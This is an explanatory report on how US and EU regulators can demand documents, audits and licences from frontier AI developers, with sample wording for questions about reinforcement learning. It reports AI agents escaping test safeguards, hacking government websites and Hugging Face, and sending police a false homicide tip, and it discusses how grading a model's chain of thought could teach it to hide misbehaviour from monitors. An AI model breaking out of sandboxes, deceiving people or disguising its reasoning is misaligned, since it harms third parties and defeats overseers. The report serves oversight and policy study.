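# Information demands, audits and licensing in the regulation of frontier AI developers

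## How frontier models are built, and two ways of overseeing their developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments can oversee such a company in two ways. They can require it to disclose information, by handing over documents, reporting regularly or opening its files to an outside auditor. Or they can set binding rules for the model, which require it to pass a test or win approval before anyone uses it and allow an official to order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The choice between them is affected by how little governments can learn about the way a model was made from examining the finished model, and by the fact that the company holds most of the records that would explain it.

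The choice became pressing in 2026, when AI agents (models that use tools such as a browser and a command line to work through long tasks on their own) entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI's agents got past the safeguards on their tests several times and hacked government websites and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Engadget reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and one of them sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection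 and competition agency, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block a model outright, but none had become law.

### The stages of training and the records they leave

The developer first collects text, code and images, much of it from the web, and removes duplicates, spam and other material it does not want the model to learn from. These choices affect the model's later behaviour. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites experiments in which removing duplicates reduced the amount of training text that a model recited from memory, and a study which found that the filters for one large web corpus had removed a disproportionate share of text associated with minorities. A developer that reports only that it used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has therefore not disclosed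 which pages it kept or how it processed them.

The next step is pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which the training software adjusts repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Afterwards, the developer has a record of the mixture and order of the data, the settings, logs of the computing, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

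Even developers that release their models' weights publish little of this information. Islam and Zaman scored 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 requirements for information on pre-training. The average score was 8.9, and the 27 releases that came with weights but little else averaged 5.19. None of the 41 adequately showed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions that developers use to grade a model, and only two gave a full account of the computing used in the final training run. Disclosure did not steadily improve over time either. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and the share of each, but its later reports contain no equivalent breakdown. The scores cover only what developers published, and a developer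 with a low score may well hold the missing information. The study also excludes closed models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell.

Post-training covers the later stages that refine a pre-trained model. The developer usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which it collects requests paired with good answers written by people or other models, and trains the model to imitate the answers.

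In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers get the scores from several sources. Human raters compare answers, following written guidelines on what counts as better. A reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' preferences, then scores far more answers than people could read. Practice environments are simulated tasks with a built-in check, such as broken software and the tests that a repair must pass. Automated graders are language models that read and score transcripts.

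A developer can accidentally reward behaviour it did not mean to reward at any of these points. OpenAI has disclosed that automated graders accidentally scored the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Developers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's evidence that the mistake did not damage this kind of monitoring and mostly agrees with the analysis. An outsider probably could not have found the error by questioning the models.

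The developer then adds safeguards around the trained model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The developer can change both without retraining the model. This is one reason why an accurate conclusion about a system can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

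Developers also train some models on the answers of other models, which is called distillation. It is a cheap way to pass on abilities, but it can pass on faults too. The answers may come from the developer's own larger model or from a competitor's, in which case each company holds part of the evidence.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, built to comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to read private code or start training runs. Internal use does not produce the complaints, press coverage and outside research that a public product does, but it can leave records. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal cases in which a model had taken unwanted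 actions, so it evidently keeps at least some such cases in enough detail to run again.

The table gives the records that each stage ordinarily leaves. A particular developer may keep less.

| Stage | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Source lists, licences, filter rules, samples of what the filters removed | Developer; data sellers hold their contracts |
| Pre-training | Data mixture and order, settings, checkpoints, computing logs | Developer; a cloud company holds usage records if the developer rents its chips |
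| Training on examples | The examples, and notes on which people or models wrote them | Developer; contractors who write examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Raters' guidelines and ratings, reward models, practice environments, graders' instructions, scored answers | Developer; rating firms and makers of environments |
| Safeguards and system prompts | Versions of prompts and filters, logs of blocked requests | Developer; business customers hold the prompts they add |
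| Distillation | Questions put to the older model and its answers | Developer of the new model; owner of the older one holds query logs |
| Internal deployment | Session transcripts, permissions, monitoring alerts | Developer |

### Why the finished model does not show how it was made

How much an outsider can see depends first on the form of release. Most customers of frontier developers use the model through an online interface and see only its answers. In the scheme that Liu and Sharma (2026) set out in *Training Witnesses*, an open-weight release adds the weights and architecture, and only a fully open release adds the training data, procedure and settings. Auditors similarly distinguish black-box access, which is limited to a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box access to its internal workings, such as the weights and activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the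 way to an answer). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures what deeper access adds, though its experiments do not cover access to weights or training data.

Even a model's weights do not include a record of the examples or rewards used to train it. Training uses every example to make small adjustments to the same set of numbers. *Puro-2B* (2026) notes that with open-weight releases generally, an independent group cannot reconstruct the original run from the weights without the exact data, its order and the complete training state.

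Researchers have still tried to infer the training data from the model itself. A membership inference test checks whether a particular text was in the training data, on the theory that a model predicts text it has seen better than text it has not. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tried this on 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained further on news articles. They set the test to wrongly flag 1% of absent articles when the training data contained nothing similar. It wrongly flagged 99.70% of absent articles when the data contained a near-copy, such as another newspaper's version of the same agency story.

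If a share π of the absent texts has a near-copy in the training data, the overall rate of false accusations is (1 − π) × 1% + π × 99.7%. The rate reaches about 11% when a tenth of the texts have near-copies, and near-copies are very common on the web. Removing duplicates before training did not fix the problem, because milder variants remained. The test could reliably establish only that the model had seen the text or one much like it. The researchers trained small models for this experiment, so the 99.7% figure should not be applied to frontier models. The reasoning behind the formula still applies, because it makes no assumption about the model.

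Distillation raises a similar problem, because resemblance alone is weak evidence that one model was copied from another. According to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), two models that different teams train separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

Rewards are even harder to infer from a finished model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides the best public illustration, though the fault it traces is trivial. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. Usage logs later showed that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the uses of the word. The setting's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of this. Staff then compared answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. In 76.2%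 of the datasets they examined, the reward for the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. As the habit grew under the Nerdy prompt, it also grew by nearly the same proportion without it. Staff also found many examples with creature words in the training data for GPT-5.5. Model-written answers can return as training examples in this way and reinforce the habit.

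An outsider could have counted how often the model mentioned goblins, and might have guessed that the Nerdy prompt was involved. The rest of the investigation required scored training answers, measurements taken during training, and the example data. This is OpenAI's own account, and even with all those records the company found the cause only after it had begun training GPT-5.5. A regulator who wants to know why a model behaves dangerously would need the same kind of records, and the behavior would probably be less conspicuous.

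Developers can release this material voluntarily. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of checkpoints from every major stage of training a 16-billion-parameter model, along with settings and data mixtures. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a release of training datasets, including preference data, and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. Frontier developers have commercial and security reasons to withhold such material, some of them good; Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. An authority that wants the material will therefore have to ask for it, and will usually have to compel developers to provide it.

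### The tools in order of force

A study-and-disclosure demand is any legal duty to give information about a model or its maker, whether once or regularly, including to an auditor. A direct product rule is a binding rule on which tests the model itself must pass, what it must contain or what it must not do before a company may offer or use it. The tools below are ordered from weakest to strongest by how far the authority can decide what happens to the model. The first three are study-and-disclosure demands when a law requires them, and the rest belong with direct product rules.

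1. A one-off demand obliges a company to answer questions or produce documents by a set date. The FTC has two main forms. A 6(b) order makes a company file a report for a study that has no specific law-enforcement purpose. A civil investigative demand is a subpoena-like order for documents, answers or testimony in an investigation of possible law-breaking, and the FTC used this form in October 2026, the subject of CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In Europe the counterpart is the request for information, the European Commission's formal request to a model provider under Article 91 of the EU AI Act.

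2. Regular disclosure obliges every covered developer to report on a schedule or after an incident, whether or not anyone suspects it of anything. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises them. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States*.

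3. An audit is an outside assessment of a developer's models, practices or claims that uses non-public information. The assessor may visit or work remotely; an embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and systems. Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028. The companies in the September accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but that is a promise, with no legal duty behind it.

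4. In a government test, officials examine the model themselves. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills in Congress, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A test yields only information until a rule attaches a consequence to failure.

5. Licensing is a rule that a model may not be trained or released until an authority has approved it. The proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and license the company as well, through a public charter that comes up for renewal every ten years, a plan that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out.

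6. Restriction or withdrawal is an order to limit a model, or to stop offering or using it. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months.

A more forceful tool does not necessarily give a regulator more information. A subpoena is among the weakest of these tools, but a regulator could still use one to learn about the reward that produced the goblins, which a test of the finished model would miss.

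The two kinds also overlap in practice. An applicant for a licence has to supply evidence, so a licensing law implicitly contains a disclosure duty. Under the MONITOR Act and the third bill, the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would do the assessing, which makes something close to an audit part of the government's decision on a model. Restrictions also depend on information, because an official can hardly restrict a model without knowing that it exists. Kwon and Casper see this as circular, since oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. Their example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025. It would let regulators ask for code, data and weights, but they would already have to know which companies to investigate, and they would see no sign of a model that its developer kept internal.

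## Demanding documents and testimony in the United States

No federal statute requires frontier developers to explain how they train their models, but the FTC can make them answer questions because its general powers over business also cover AI companies. It has used those powers on frontier developers at least four times since 2023. As of early December 2026, only one of the four inquiries seems to have led to a published report, which was about investment contracts.

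### How the FTC compels an answer

The commissioners who run the FTC must authorize every demand by resolution. For a 6(b) study, they vote on the specific orders, and the FTC announces the vote, the recipients and the subjects. A single commissioner can sign a civil investigative demand under a resolution that the Commission passed earlier. Some of these earlier resolutions, called omnibus resolutions, cover a whole field for years. In November 2023, the Commission adopted a ten-year omnibus resolution for AI products and services, so staff may not need a new vote to demand documents from a developer.

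The legal threshold for a civil investigative demand is low. Under the statute, the FTC can send one to a company that may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive act, whoever committed it. It can therefore send a demand to a contractor or an outside evaluator that it does not suspect of anything. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described a stricter threshold in a letter, writing that the FTC must have "reason to believe" that a company possesses evidence of such an act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023).

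The order sets out definitions, questions, document requests, the period they cover and a deadline. On 28 October 2026, for example, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to nine companies about personalised pricing, the use of personal data to set prices and pay. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the companies must meet FTC staff within 14 days and answer within 45 days of service. Almost all the requests go back to January 2023. The FTC defined "document" to include chats, texts, and content on employees' own devices and in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A definition this broad would matter at a frontier developer, where staff probably discuss problems with a training run in chat long before anyone writes a memo about them.

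The meeting over scope largely determines what the company must provide. The company's lawyers usually argue that a request is too broad or too costly, and offer documents from a shorter period, files from fewer employees, or a sample. FTC staff can accept these limits and extend the deadline. If the two sides do not agree, the company can petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand, but FTC rules allow it to raise only objections it has already raised with staff.

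If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Courts usually enforce these demands. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which concerned reports the FTC had required from salt producers, they have asked only whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is definite enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC Act also sets a daily forfeiture of $100, before adjustment for inflation, for an overdue 6(b) report, which is too little to trouble a frontier developer. Litigation would still delay the FTC, and a model may be obsolete by the time it ends.

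The FTC normally keeps its investigations secret. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* explains that outsiders rarely learn of one until the agency sues or closes the matter, sometimes with a published letter. Section 6(f) of the FTC Act lets the agency publish some of what it collects when this serves the public interest, a power that The Regulatory Review hoped it would use in the case of OpenAI. But the same section protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Most details of post-training would probably qualify, so the FTC could learn about a flawed reward and be unable to disclose it publicly.

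A 6(b) order is suited to studying a whole industry, such as how developers use automated graders. The companies answer in writing, and the FTC can publish a report that describes common practice and informs its later decisions. If the FTC suspects wrongdoing, for example that a developer misled its customers about its safeguards, a civil investigative demand is more suitable. It can compel testimony as well as documents, and the investigation ends in a lawsuit, a settlement or a decision to take no action.

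The Paperwork Reduction Act limits the size of a 6(b) study that the FTC wants to start quickly. An agency needs clearance from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, which involves two rounds of public comment. For a larger study of companies that buy patents to sue over them, the FTC asked for comments in September 2013 and got clearance in August 2014. Its study of AI partnerships had five recipients, its study of companion chatbots seven and its pricing study nine. All three numbers are below the threshold, although the FTC's announcements of the two AI studies do not mention the Act. The Act exempts investigations of specific companies, so it does not restrict civil investigative demands.

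Nine recipients are enough to cover the leading frontier developers. The limit would matter if the FTC also wanted to ask the same questions of rating firms, makers of practice environments and data sellers, which hold some post-training records.

### Four demands and their results

| Start | Form | Recipients | Main subjects | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Civil investigative demand | OpenAI | Training, privacy, data security, false statements about people, advertising | None apparent |
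| January 2024 | 6(b) orders | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Investments and partnerships | Staff report after almost 12 months |
| September 2025 | 6(b) orders | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI | Effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers | No report apparent after almost 15 months |
| October 2026 | Civil investigative demands | OpenAI, Anthropic | Security incidents, safeguards, marketing, privacy policies | Demands for testimony; no formal action apparent |

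The public knows most about the 2023 demand because *The Washington Post* published a partly redacted copy it had obtained. The FTC asked OpenAI 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023). The trade publication CIO Dive reported that the FTC wanted a detailed description of the data used to develop each large language model since mid-2020, including how OpenAI had obtained the data, what categories of content it contained and how the company vetted its sources. The FTC also asked whether OpenAI had scraped the data from websites or bought it from others, and what the company did to remove personal information, according to ArentFox Schiff.

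The FTC also asked how OpenAI refined its models. According to *The Regulatory Review*, it explicitly asked about "reinforcement learning through human feedback". LexBlog's *FTC Launches Anticipated Investigation of OpenAI Inc* (2023) also lists fine-tuning and retraining among the subjects. OpenAI had to say who took part in training, what role human feedback played and who oversaw the work, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. Mintz mentions internal policies for overseeing human reviewers, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* mentions policies for assessing risk before releasing a new model.

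These questions covered the right stages of development. Judging by the lawyers' summaries, though, the FTC mostly asked for descriptions and policies, and a policy on supervising raters does not show which behaviour the ratings rewarded. The FTC was cleverer in asking for complaints about the "safety challenges" that OpenAI had listed in a published document on GPT-4, including false statements, weapons and cyberattacks, because a company can hardly claim not to understand categories it wrote.

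OpenAI's answers have not become public, and the FTC does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a closure in the nearly three and a half years since it sent the demand. The demand may still have been useful to the agency. ArentFox Schiff points out that many investigations end without enforcement, and that the answers would teach FTC staff about a new technology either way. But other regulators and researchers have learned only which questions the FTC asked.

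The partnership study had a clearer result, a staff report that the FTC issued on 17 January 2025 (FTC, 2025). *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024) dates the orders to 25 January 2024. The study covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The FTC gave the companies 45 days to supply the agreements, the reasons for them, their effect on product releases and governance, and analyses of competition. It also asked for whatever the companies had told other governments about these subjects, which is an easy way to find inconsistent answers.

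The published list of subjects for that study did not include model training. Much of the evidence was signed contracts, which may have helped because they already existed and both sides could read them in the same way. Records of post-training are more scattered, and FTC staff would need some technical skill to know which ones to request.

For the chatbot study, the FTC asked seven companies how they test for harm before and after release, how they develop and approve characters, how they generate answers and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC's public summary does not mention a question about whether the companies use engagement, such as the length of a conversation, as a reward in reinforcement learning, although the orders themselves may include one. The question is important because a model trained with this reward could become harmful to a lonely teenager without anyone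 having planned it.

The 2026 investigation is the first of the four to concern agents that entered other people's systems. An FTC spokesperson confirmed it on 30 September, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), a source said that the demands of 14 October ran to more than 50 pages for each company. The source also said that the FTC would compel top executives to testify and would later send demands to other organisations.

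The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives 12 days after demanding the documents. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Witnesses under a civil investigative demand testify to the agency, normally in private, and not before Congress, as CBS News had described the planned testimony. By 4 November the FTC had given no dates for the testimony and taken no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

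Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on the day of the testimony demands, and it had to warn investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Infobae also reports that the investigation includes METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse their incidents. Outside evaluators may hold some of the best evidence about an incident, but developers may become more careful about what they show evaluators if they expect them to be subpoenaed.

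The press reports don't mention any questions about training, but nobody has published the text. Documents about an incident might show what an agent did and which safeguard failed without showing why training made the behaviour likely.

### How to ask about post-training

An information demand is useful only if it goes to a company that can answer it. When the FTC announced its pricing orders in October 2026, it criticised its own earlier study for questioning consultancies instead of the businesses that set prices. The study had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions", according to the FTC's announcement as quoted by National Law Review. An agency would repeat the mistake if it asked only rating firms about human feedback. Those firms can supply guidelines and ratings, but the developer decides how to turn ratings into rewards.

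The wording matters as much. A vague question might read:

> Describe your post-training process, including any use of human feedback.

A developer could truthfully answer in two pages that it collects examples of good responses, trains a reward model on people's preferences, applies reinforcement learning and reviews the result for safety. This answer would be true of almost any frontier model. It would not mention that a reward favoured the word "goblin" or that automated graders had accidentally scored a model's written reasoning, both faults that OpenAI later disclosed.

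A more precise version might read:

> For each model that the company used internally or offered to others between 1 January and 30 September 2026:
>
> (a) List every source of reward used in reinforcement learning, and state whether it was a person, a reward model, an automated test or another AI model.
>
> (b) Produce every version of the instructions given to each source, with the dates of use.
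>
> (c) State which parts of the model's output each source could read, including any reasoning written before the answer.
>
> (d) For each source, produce 200 requests chosen at random by a method agreed with agency staff, with every answer the model gave to them during training and its score.
>
> (e) List every occasion when company staff found or suspected that a reward had encouraged unintended behaviour. Give the date, the models affected and the action taken, and produce the messages and reports in which staff discussed it.
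>
> If a record no longer exists, state when the company deleted it and why.

The reference to internal use extends the demand to models that the company has not released. Part (c) should reveal an accident like OpenAI's, provided the company has noticed it or checks before answering. Part (d) requires several answers to the same request, which allows the kind of comparison that exposed the goblin reward. Part (e) relies on what staff already know and will probably produce the most useful information for the least work.

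The company will object to the cost, especially of part (d). Agency staff could reasonably accept fewer models or a smaller sample. They should not accept a written summary in place of the scored answers, because the summary would reflect only what the company had already noticed. Even an honest answer to part (e) would have the same weakness, since OpenAI was slow to trace the goblins.

Precise questions miss whatever the drafter did not think of. An agency can reduce this risk by first asking for an inventory of training runs, datasets, graders and contractors, and then writing its detailed questions. The FTC did part of this in 2023, when it asked OpenAI for organisational charts and contracts. Agencies should take testimony last, and should hear from the people who ran the reinforcement learning as well as from chief executives, who may not know how a particular grader worked.

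### Is existing law enough?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, says the United States should use the legal tools it already has. In a speech on 25 September 2026, covered in The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he compared an AI agent to a tool and suggested that the developers who instruct agents are liable for the harm those agents do. He also suggested that the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could apply to AI developers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he would consider new powers once product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient.

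He is cautious partly because he distrusts the companies. Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* quotes him warning about AI companies that support new regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. The worry is reasonable, since large developers could help write rules that only they can afford to follow.

Ferguson is right that existing law is enough to open an investigation. The FTC needed no new statute to send its demands, which went out 19 days after his speech. It is much less clear that the conduct the FTC finds will be illegal. Its main legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, and much of what makes a frontier model dangerous may not be unfair or deceptive.

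To bring a deception case, the FTC needs a misleading statement or omission. If a developer told customers that it tested its agents in sealed environments, and the agents repeatedly got out, the FTC would have some grounds for a case. A case against a developer that had promised nothing would be harder to bring, so the law gives companies a reason to say less about safety. Public commitments and compulsory disclosure counteract this by creating statements that the FTC can check. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce even the voluntary promises in the September accord on this basis.

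A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. The practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Ferguson has read this test strictly. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that showing others could misuse the tool did not prove injury. The FTC under his leadership cancelled the order against Rytr at the end of 2025.

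On that strict reading, the law only partly fits the cases that have caused most concern. The intrusion at Hugging Face harmed a company that could hardly have avoided it, but the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers. The false homicide tip wasted the time of the Philadelphia police, who are not consumers of the model either. The accidental grading of written reasoning may have made misbehaviour harder to detect without injuring anyone. If a developer uses a dangerous model only internally, there are no customers to deceive, and the FTC could do little under the unfairness test until the model causes harm.

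Hacking law has a different gap, because the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are poorly suited to agents. Ferguson says that companies' logs show agents carrying out their instructions. But an agent told to pass a test may break into a website to do so, and its developer may have intended only for it to pass the test. Section 5 generally requires no proof of intent, so Ferguson's comparison of agents to tools works better under consumer law than under hacking law.

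The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can negotiate a consent order, a binding settlement that sets requirements for the company's future conduct, and seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating an earlier order on privacy.

Cruz made the opposite complaint in his 2023 letter, that the FTC had already exceeded its powers by asking OpenAI about training data. He argued that the agency traditionally acts on the harm from a product's use, not on its design, and compared the demand to regulating the design of mobile phones to enforce the do-not-call registry. He also feared that a search for bias in training data would turn into policing speech. This is a serious argument against letting the FTC dictate what goes into a training set, but a weaker one against a demand for information, because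 how a company trained a model can be relevant to whether its claims about the model were true. Still, a company could use the argument to resist questions about post-training. The FTC can make this harder by connecting each question to a public claim or a known incident.

Existing law gives the FTC strong powers to investigate incidents but fairly weak powers to prevent them. Ferguson's position is most persuasive when a developer has misled its customers or injured consumers, and least persuasive for risks that arise before release.

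### Congressional inquiries

Congressional committees can also compel documents and testimony, and they do not have to suspect unfair or deceptive conduct. They need a subject on which Congress could legislate, which includes the training of AI models. Their hearings can be public. But if a witness refuses to comply, the committee has to go through a contempt process, which can take months or longer.

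Individual members of Congress can request information but cannot subpoena it on their own. In 2023, Cruz gave the FTC two weeks to answer eight questions, but his party was in the minority in the Senate and he could not compel a response. The majority generally controls the subpoena power, and Democrats will take it over in both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, which reports this change, keeps a running list of the technology investigations that members have said they will pursue.

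General questions from Congress can produce general answers. In 2026, a committee demanded information on whether Uber, Instacart and other companies use customers' data to set prices. Uber and Instacart said publicly that they do not use personal information in this way. To get more than a denial about AI training, a committee would need to ask precise questions, as the FTC should. It could also ask the FTC for the records that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over, because the FTC Act's confidentiality rules do not allow the agency to withhold them from Congress.

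## Requesting information under the EU AI Act, and what can follow

The FTC has to connect its questions about AI to unfair or deceptive business practices, but the European Commission can base its questions on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which may pose a systemic risk, meaning roughly harm on a scale that would affect the EU as a whole. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risk, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

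These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles most of the enforcement.

### From a conversation to a fine

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an escalating sequence in which the Commission can request information, then evaluate the model, then require changes. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses at any step. However, the Act's conditions sometimes let the Commission skip a step.

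| Step | What the Commission must show first | What it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Nothing | Voluntary explanations and, before a measure, commitments it can make binding |
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Documents and written answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers were insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model |
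| Measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a systemic risk also needs serious concern arising from an evaluation | Compliance, reduction of the risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, after the provider has had a chance to respond | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

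The AI Office can choose to propose a structured dialogue before making a request or taking a measure, and the Act sets no fine for a provider that declines. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, much as the FTC does with a consent order.

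Under Article 91, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can request information from a provider without suspecting a violation. It must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The provider's lawyers may write the reply, but the provider remains fully responsible for it.

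Outsiders can prompt a request too. The Commission has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. A third of its members can ask for an information request, though the AI Office may refuse (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider. Mondaq expects these complaints to become more important, which seems plausible because business customers often notice faults that a regulator would not.

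Article 91 is narrower than a civil investigative demand. It covers only the provider, so the Commission could not use it to question a rating firm or an outside evaluator such as METR, and it does not provide for testimony. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. Officials might therefore be able to question staff about a product such as a chatbot, but their powers over the underlying model do not include interviews.

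An official who wants to know about post-training should ask the developer for its contractors' guidelines and the messages in which staff discussed faults. The request would also need to explain how the records relate to a legal duty. For example, the Commission could ask for the instructions given to automated graders, arguing that a provider cannot properly assess the risk of deceptive behaviour without knowing whether training rewarded it. A general request for "information about reinforcement learning" would be easier to dispute.

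If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. This gives companies a reason to answer properly, because an evaluation is much more intrusive than a request for information. The Commission can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, without requesting information first. A formal alert from the scientific panel would usually trigger this, and a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert. In both cases the AI Office must consult the Board, which represents the member states, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation.

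The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that employees have. Officials may also inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, because the provider could otherwise see which tests they ran and train the model to pass them.

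The regulation's list does not mention training data or scored answers from reinforcement learning. Officials might obtain some of this material through employee-level access, but Article 91 is a safer basis for requesting it.

The AI Office may have too few staff to use this access on several models at once. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help, and it must consider any contracts they have had with providers in at least the previous 12 months.

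The conditions for measures under Article 93 are oddly uneven. The Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but the provision does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated cause for concern. It can restrict, withdraw or recall the model by showing only that this is necessary and appropriate. On paper, withdrawing a model is therefore easier to justify than requiring the provider to make it safer, although a court would probably ask why a milder measure was not enough.

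The implementing regulation lets the Commission act even sooner if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It can then temporarily keep a model off the market on a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

### How large a fine could be

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. If *T* is turnover, the maximum is:

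max(€15 million, 0.03 × *T*)

The two amounts, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal when turnover is €500 million. The Commission could fine a frontier developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to 3% of that, or €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine of €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover and could easily ruin it.

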